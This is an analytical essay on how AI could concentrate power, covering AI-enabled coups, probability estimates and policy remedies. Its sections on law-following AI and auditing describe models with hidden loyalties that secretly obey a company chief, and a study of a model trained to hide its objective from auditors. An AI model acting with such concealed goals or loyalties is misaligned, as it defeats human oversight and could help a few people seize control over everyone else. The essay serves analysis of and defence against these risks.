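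Exclusive access already exists in a limited form. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was unusually good at hacking. This was a reasonable precaution, but it gave a few organisations an ability that everyone else lacked. If future models could also plan military campaigns or persuade people unusually well, the same precaution would give those organisations a much larger advantage.

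*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) suggests that the best strategy for someone who wanted to rule the world might be to first seize control of the country that leads in AI. The United States currently leads.

Power could also concentrate gradually, without a coup, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview. Courts, legislatures and journalists work at human speed, and might not keep up with organisations that use AI to make most of their decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer one Soviet ultimatum.

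### Which actors could gain control

Cotra thinks a company with a large enough lead could overpower its own government. Police and armies may come to need AI to protect them from other AI. If only one company's models were good enough, the government would depend on that company for its defence. The models could secretly obey the company's chief executive rather than the government. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

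Forethought considers a private company less likely to gain such power than a government or a group of governments. The company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over once the danger is clear. A reader of Cotra's article replied that full or partial nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. He added that nationalisation could also concentrate power.

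The events of 2026 mostly support this reply. A single export directive made Anthropic switch off its two best models. But officials can only stop what they know about, and METR learned how fast Anthropic was moving because Anthropic gave it access. Officials would also have to act quickly. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to rule on Anthropic's designation, and if AI capability doubled every two weeks, it would double 13 times in six months.

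An autocracy would not face this obstacle, because the people who could stop the project would be the ones running it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) lists the actors he worries about in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies. He has an interest in this ranking because he heads an AI company, although he could have left companies off the list.

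To get ahead, China would have to overcome a large disadvantage in compute and a lag of several months in its models. This might happen if China stole American models, or if the United States slowed down and China did not. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues, however, that an autocratic government is not necessarily aggressive. The Chinese government could use AI to entrench its power at home without threatening anyone else. That would be terrible for 1.4 billion people, but they are less than a fifth of humanity, so it would not be extreme power concentration by Stead and Hobbs's definition.

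An elected leader could also ally with a leading AI company, combining the leader's legal authority and army with the company's AI. This would remove the main obstacle a company would face if it acted alone, because the government would no longer want to stop it. Such an alliance would also be the most dangerous version of the fusion that Bremmer describes.

A US president has already had close personal ties with technology executives, but those ties have not been stable. Trump and Musk threatened each other within days of Musk's leaving the government. A president and a company that tried to use AI to gain lasting control would also have to get past courts, Congress, rival companies and the next election, and each would have to trust the other with the AI.

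### What the probability estimates measure

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post for Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, estimates how likely these routes are. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. More than half of the 23 percent comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. In nonplus's view, the most likely are an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and an elected leader joining with an AI company. Company leaders acting without a government account for only about 8 percent.

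Doubting either assumption lowers the estimate. For example, a reader might think that superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of arriving this century and that developers would then have a 70 percent chance of making it obedient. The overall chance would be 0.8 × 0.7 × 23 percent, or about 13 percent. The remaining possibilities include other dangers, such as superintelligence that nobody controls.

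The 23 percent comes from intuitive estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also intuitive estimates. The model can make its inputs consistent with one another but cannot show that they are right. nonplus acknowledges that the ranges are wide.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has put the chance that an AI company's chief executive becomes dictator at 2 to 20 percent. No one has ever become a dictator this way, so the estimate has to rely on judgement. The range includes nonplus's 8 percent, but it is so wide that this is only weak confirmation. The two estimates also cover different outcomes, since a company leader could share control with 20 others without being a dictator.

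*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a much larger group, 272 experts, in three rounds in late 2025. Participants rated risks in their own areas of expertise, read one another's reasons anonymously and could then change their answers. On average, they estimated an 18 percent chance that "power centralization" would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies continued as before. The estimate fell to 11 percent with practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks.

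| Estimate | What it refers to | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 23 percent (nonplus) | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence this century that obeys the people controlling it |
| 8 percent (nonplus) | The same, through a company leader alone | The same |
| 18 percent (Saeri and colleagues) | Catastrophic harm from concentrated power by 2030 | No additional efforts to reduce AI risks |
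| 11 percent (Saeri and colleagues) | The same | Practical, cost-effective efforts |

The survey's 18 percent figure was based on a broad definition of catastrophe, which included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Its description of the risk also included unfair distribution of AI's benefits. An expert could therefore have expected a catastrophe without expecting anyone to seize power.

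Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 percent, partly because one of them set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths. They also warn that their own percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The 95 percent confidence interval around the 18 percent estimate, from 12.1 to 24.8, reflects how much the average might have changed with different experts, but not how wrong the experts might be.

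Even informed forecasters can misjudge things that are much easier to measure than the chance of a world takeover. Mowshowitz points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate. Forecasts of a takeover could be off by much more, in either direction. People who already found the subject worrying may also be more likely to study it. These forecasts are therefore better evidence that informed people take the risk seriously than of how large it is.

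Amodei avoids giving a number and writes that nothing in his essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". But like nonplus, he ranks governments as a greater danger than companies acting alone. This agreement is more useful than the percentages because others can examine the reason for it, which is that governments, unlike companies, already have armies.

### Why a lead might matter less

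The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will change society over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first power stations opened, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work. Hospitals and banks are slow to adopt AI for important decisions because mistakes can do serious harm. A company with a superb model could not use it to control a country's weapons or finances unless someone had connected the model to them.

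Slow adoption is a strong objection to the idea that a company could go from a research lead to world control within months. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI can speed up AI research, because a developer can use its own models immediately, without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to adopt them. Governments can also force faster adoption. Musk's team got access to federal payment systems within weeks because the president wanted it to.

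Physical production would slow a leader down too. ASML already cannot meet demand for its chipmaking machines, and even much better software could not make chips on machines that have not been built. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts an enormous acceleration in technology but expects less of it in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. A leader that wanted millions of robots would need factories, metals and electricity, and other countries would see it building the factories.

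Forethought suggests that those countries might threaten war, or threaten to withhold parts needed for chipmaking, unless the leader shared its models. They might also steal the models or attack the data centres. A successful theft could erase a three-month lead in a day, although the thief would still need chips to run the models. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

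Nuclear weapons make world conquest especially hard. Suppose a rival could launch 200 warheads at the country leading in AI, whose defences had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all 200 would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so at least one would probably get through. The leading country would need almost perfect defences before it could safely attack.

Amodei is not sure that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI, which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such AI might find ways to defeat the weapons before anyone launched them. It might also help a country gain control through propaganda and surveillance, so that no single event seemed serious enough to justify a nuclear response.

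Slow adoption, scarce chips and nuclear weapons make it harder for one country or company to dominate the rest of the world, but they protect people much less from their own government. A government already has soldiers, police and records on its citizens, it can order its agencies to adopt AI, and foreign nuclear weapons will not stop it from cancelling an election. A head of government might therefore need only a small lead in AI, or none, to entrench himself at home, while a company or a foreign power would need a very large one to dominate the world.

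## What could keep power spread out, and what each measure costs

Governments and researchers have proposed measures to stop a small group from gaining lasting control through AI. Some would weaken dominant companies or give more people access to powerful models, while others would change whom AI systems obey or who supervises their developers. But restraining one powerful actor can strengthen another. 80,000 Hours warns, for example, that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

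### Antitrust cases and rules on bundling

Antitrust law lets a court break up a monopolist or order it to change how it treats competitors. American courts have ruled in two cases that Google holds illegal monopolies, and both times they declined to break it up.

The Justice Department brought the first case, against Google, in October 2020. Google handled about 90 percent of American searches and paid tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024, but in September 2025 he rejected a request to make it sell its Chrome browser. According to the Justice Department, he banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, browser and Gemini AI app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Google therefore cannot pay a phone maker to install Gemini and keep ChatGPT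 off the phone.

Google appealed, saying that people use its search engine because they want to (Mulholland 2026, *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*). The government and a group of states also appealed (Bloomberg Law 2026, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*). The Department of Justice argues that Mehta used the wrong legal test when he refused to ban Google's payments altogether (*Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States*, 2026). Both sides have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

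The second case, from 2023, concerns the technology that websites and advertisers use to trade advertising space. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange. Google must instead let rival exchanges work with its software for publishers on the same terms as its own exchange (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). The order lasts six years, while the government had asked for 15. Brinkema also took into account that AI might disrupt online advertising, but this is a weak reason to expect Google to lose its power, because Google is a leading AI developer.

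Google's parent company, Alphabet, gained $1.3 trillion in value in the year after the search ruling, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Enthusiasm about AI probably drove much of the gain, but the court's restrictions evidently did not frighten investors. European regulators may go further. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission has said only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct in advertising.

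The Federal Trade Commission did worse against Meta, which it sued in December 2020, arguing that the company had kept a monopoly in social networking by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta had no monopoly because it competes with YouTube and TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly* attributes the defeat to slow litigation in a market that changed quickly. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the agency was still trying to revive the case in October 2026.

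The main drawback of antitrust is that it is slow. The search and Meta cases have each taken about six years, and neither is over. At this pace, a court ruling against an AI company would be ruling on a market several model generations out of date. Antitrust also gives officials a way to threaten companies, since a president who controls the prosecutors can offer to drop a case in exchange for something. Even a successful breakup would not change the high fixed costs that keep the number of frontier developers small. The order to share search data may help more than a breakup would, much as the 1956 AT&T decree helped inventors by opening up patents.

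Rules on bundling are meant to stop a company from using its strength in one product to sell another. In July 2025 Britain's competition authority found that Microsoft's licence terms made its software more expensive to run on other companies' clouds. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers leave, and from January 2027 it is due to ban switching fees. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, China approved the purchase on condition that Nvidia did not force customers to buy chips and networking equipment together.

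Such rules can make products worse, because chips and networks that one company designs together may be faster. Governments can also use the rules for other purposes. In September 2025, China announced that Nvidia had broken the Mellanox conditions, while Chinese and American officials were negotiating over trade.

### Letting more people use the best models

Publishing a model's weights gives others a copy that the developer cannot take back. This is the most widely tried way to spread access to AI, and it has already given governments and businesses an alternative to renting American models. People can also study an open-weight model more thoroughly than one they reach through a website.

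The same permanence is the main objection to open release. If a model turns out to help people build biological weapons, its developer cannot withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards with modest retraining. A hidden loyalty in a published model would also spread to the models built on it, although outsiders would have a better chance of finding it.

Open models would do less to spread power if AI began to improve much faster. They trail the best closed models by about four months. With that lag, the closed models are about 1.6 times as capable if capability doubles every six months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. Developers may also stop publishing their best work once it becomes valuable or dangerous enough.

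Cotra proposes a different rule, which would require a company to sell any model it used internally. A company could no longer keep its best AI to itself while it developed weapons or trained the next model. Brinkema's order to Google follows a similar principle by giving competitors the same connection to Google's software that Google's own exchange has, but nobody has applied the principle to frontier AI.

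The rule would need to do more than require a company to offer its model for sale. The company could charge a price nobody would pay, or keep 99 percent of its chips for its own use of the model and offer customers the rest. To prevent this, regulators would have to set prices or divide up computing power, which would give them a great deal of influence over the company.

Some models are also too dangerous to sell to everyone. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic would have had to offer its Mythos model to the public or stop using it. If companies waited until a model was safe to sell, the rule would slow their AI research. That could help if AI is improving too fast to control, but companies in countries without the rule would gain ground.

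80,000 Hours suggests a compromise in which developers would share their best models widely when this was safe, and otherwise with several trusted groups, such as Congress and auditors. It also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, which would make it harder for one government to switch off everyone's AI but would create more places to protect from thieves.

### Training AI to obey the law

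Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, partly because they fear punishment. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) worry that governments and companies could replace them with "AI henchmen" that would do anything their owners asked, and argue that developers should train AI agents to refuse to break the law. Cotra likewise wants companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, and to adopt internal controls that would make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train a model to do otherwise.

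Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the document covers Anthropic's general models and says that some specialised ones do not fully fit it. A military model, where such a rule would matter most, might be one of the exceptions.

Outsiders would have to check that a company had trained its model as promised. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's parameters and training data, while the team that failed could only use the model as a customer would. Auditors therefore need that deeper access, which creates more opportunities for theft. The experiment was easier than a real audit because the teams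 knew the model had been trained to hide something. A more capable model might also conceal its goal better.

Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If each of three suppliers had a 5 percent chance of selling a model with a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one model was disloyal would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single supplier. But the chance that all three were disloyal would be 0.05³, or about 0.01 percent. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal models can stop a disloyal one, and if the suppliers did not all copy the flaw from the same source.

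Training AI to obey the law protects people from a company or an official who breaks the law, but not from a government that can rewrite it. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. After that, an AI that simply obeyed German law would have obeyed Hitler. In China today, a law-following AI would help the Communist Party censor its critics.

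A developer could instead train AI to refuse to follow illegitimate laws. The Enabling Act passed after the Nazis had arrested or driven away many opposing members of parliament, so an AI might have judged it invalid. But the AI would then be deciding which governments deserved obedience, by a standard its developer had chosen.

Even in a democracy, the law can be unclear for months. In 2026 one American court ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon in cases about the same blacklisting. An AI could refuse to take drastic or irreversible actions until the courts had settled such a dispute. This would make a sudden coup harder, but it could also stop a government from acting quickly in a real emergency.

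### State laws and the attempts to override them

Most binding American rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also regularly summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which gives officials some information about models that a company never releases.

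New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

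| Law | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety plans and protection for whistleblowers | Officials cannot use it to block a release |
| New York, RAISE Act | Faster incident reports | A first violation costs at most $1 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Audits start only in 2028 |

Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $47 billion in May 2026, or $1 million about every 11 minutes, so bad publicity or a lawsuit might deter a company more than the fine. The laws also focus on disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. That definition would probably not cover a chief executive using AI to gain political influence gradually and without violence.

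Opponents of state AI laws have repeatedly tried to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose rules his administration considered too burdensome. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York was registering developers by November 2026.

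A single national standard would spare companies from following many sets of rules, which is especially expensive for small companies. Federal agencies also know more than the states about threats from abroad. But the federal measures of 2026 impose almost no legal duties on companies. If Congress overrode state laws without passing strong rules of its own, AI companies would answer mostly to informal requests from the president. State laws keep some authority out of the president's hands, though companies can lobby states too.

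### AI for legislatures and courts

Oversight also depends on whether the overseers can keep up. If the White House and the leading companies used AI to write thousands of pages of proposals a week, members of Congress would need similar tools to find a harmful clause before voting. Judges would need help with large numbers of filings, and without it they might defer to whichever side had the better AI.

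In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1. A cheap subscription helps with routine work, but it does not give Congress the unreleased models that companies share with security agencies. It may also make lawmakers dependent on a company they are supposed to regulate. A model could favour its developer in ways too small for any individual user to notice, for example by describing an AI bill's drawbacks at greater length than its benefits.

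Congress could reduce these risks by using models from competing companies and running open-weight models on its own computers. It would also need staff who could test the models. Until 1995, Congress funded an Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science and technology. A similar office would cost very little compared with what AI companies spend, but it would still rely on developers for information about their newest models.

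### One project or many

Decisions about competition and access depend partly on how many frontier projects there should be. When several companies have similarly capable models, one that pauses to make its model safer may be overtaken by one that does not. More projects also mean more places a model could leak from. If each project had an independent 10 percent chance of having its model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft among four projects would be 34 percent.

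A single AI project could have better security, and it could slow down without a domestic competitor overtaking it. But whoever controlled it would have no domestic rival with AI of similar strength. It would also be a more valuable target for spies. The Manhattan Project was a single project with wartime secrecy, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others gave its designs to the Soviet Union.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and leading companies. The partners would buy chips, build a data centre in the United States and train a frontier model there. If the first model succeeded, they would build larger ones. Chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively. Private companies could still train smaller models, but most frontier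 training would move into the joint project.

Belfield ranks this partnership against private projects and a purely national one on seven qualities.

| Project | Legitimate | Secure against theft | Safe | Non-adversarial | Peaceful | Hard to misuse | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| National | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Allied partnership | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

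A rank of 1 is best. If all seven qualities count equally, the partnership's ranks total 10, while those of private and national projects each total 16. These ranks are Belfield's judgements, not measurements, and the partnership ranks last on feasibility.

Belfield concedes that the plan would be "a concentration of power", reducing perhaps four frontier projects to perhaps one. But he argues that rising costs were already concentrating AI in a few companies, and that a project with many partners would find it hard to plan anything in secret. A clear lead over China would also give the project time for safety tests.

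The plan relies heavily on allies to restrain the United States, yet Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions. Allies could object or leave, but the data centre would be on American soil. Belfield compares the plan to the F-35 fighter programme, which several countries helped to pay for. When Turkey, one of those partners, bought Russian air defences in 2019, the United States expelled it. Europe's sudden loss of access to Mythos in 2026 also gives allies less reason to expect Washington to consult them.

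China would have reason to fear the partnership too, since Belfield's plan would keep denying it the best chips. He suggests the partners could reassure China by sharing evidence of when they trained models and how much computing power they used. But if China expected the project to give its rivals a permanent advantage, this evidence might not prevent a faster race or an attack.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that merging Western AGI projects into one would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. They think the effects on racing and security could be good or bad. Merging projects is also easier than separating them, which supports their view. A government that kept several projects could combine them in an emergency, while the people in charge of a single project would have little reason to give up control.

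80,000 Hours points out that it is sometimes possible to limit concentration without accepting more danger. Audits can reveal both a model that secretly serves its developer and one that pursues goals of its own, and better security protects any number of projects. Regulation could also require every company to run the same safety tests, so that none fell behind by being careful. That would reduce the pressure to race within a country, but only an international agreement would bind foreign competitors.

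### Who can stop a project, see inside it and share its gains

The number of projects matters less if people outside a project can stop it. The table compares three ways to organise frontier AI.

| | Nationalised project | Regulated private firms | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it? | The head of government, and a legislature or court if it has real independence | The company's leaders, and regulators with legal power to do so | Member states, under whatever voting rule they agree |
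| Who sees inside? | Officials with security clearance | Staff, auditors and some officials | Inspectors from several countries |
| Who shares the gains? | The government, and citizens if it chooses | Owners and staff, customers, and the public through taxes | Countries named in the agreement |

Nationalisation would give elected leaders formal control of the companies, but secrecy could leave everyone else with less control. Harry Truman learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after Roosevelt's death made him president. Buying the companies would also be expensive, since OpenAI alone was reportedly worth about $1.4 trillion in September 2026. The government would receive the profits, but it would depend less on taxpayers, the situation Drago and Laine fear. Equity stakes or the Sanders bill would give the public a share of the gains without the government running the companies.

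Regulated private firms preserve more separate centres of power. A company can refuse a government order, a court can protect the company, and customers can move to a competitor. However, the company's owners keep most of the profits, and regulators see little of what it does unless the law requires disclosure. The arrangement also works badly if one company gets so far ahead of its competitors that the government depends on it for defence.

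An international body could prevent one country from making all the decisions. Belfield proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, with access to advanced chips as the reward for cooperating. Inspectors could send challenges to randomly chosen chips and look for slow replies, which might reveal that the chips were busy with secret training. If a secret project occupied 10 percent of a data centre's chips, 50 random checks would have a 99.5 percent chance of reaching at least one of them. The checks could show that a chip was in use, but not whether the resulting model had a hidden loyalty.

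Inspection alone does not give anyone the power to stop a project. North Korea expelled the nuclear agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Belfield describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after every participating government had approved it with a digital key. This would give each government a veto that did not depend on anyone's promises, as long as nobody could tamper with the chips or make chips that didn't require the keys.

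Requiring everyone's approval could also stop the body from acting, while a majority vote could let smaller countries overrule the United States, which would probably refuse to join on those terms. The International Monetary Fund gives richer countries more votes. The United States has about 16.5 percent, and because major decisions need 85 percent, it can block them alone. An AI body with similar rules might attract both superpowers by giving each a veto. Other countries would then have inspectors and a share of the benefits, but they could not stop either superpower from leaving.
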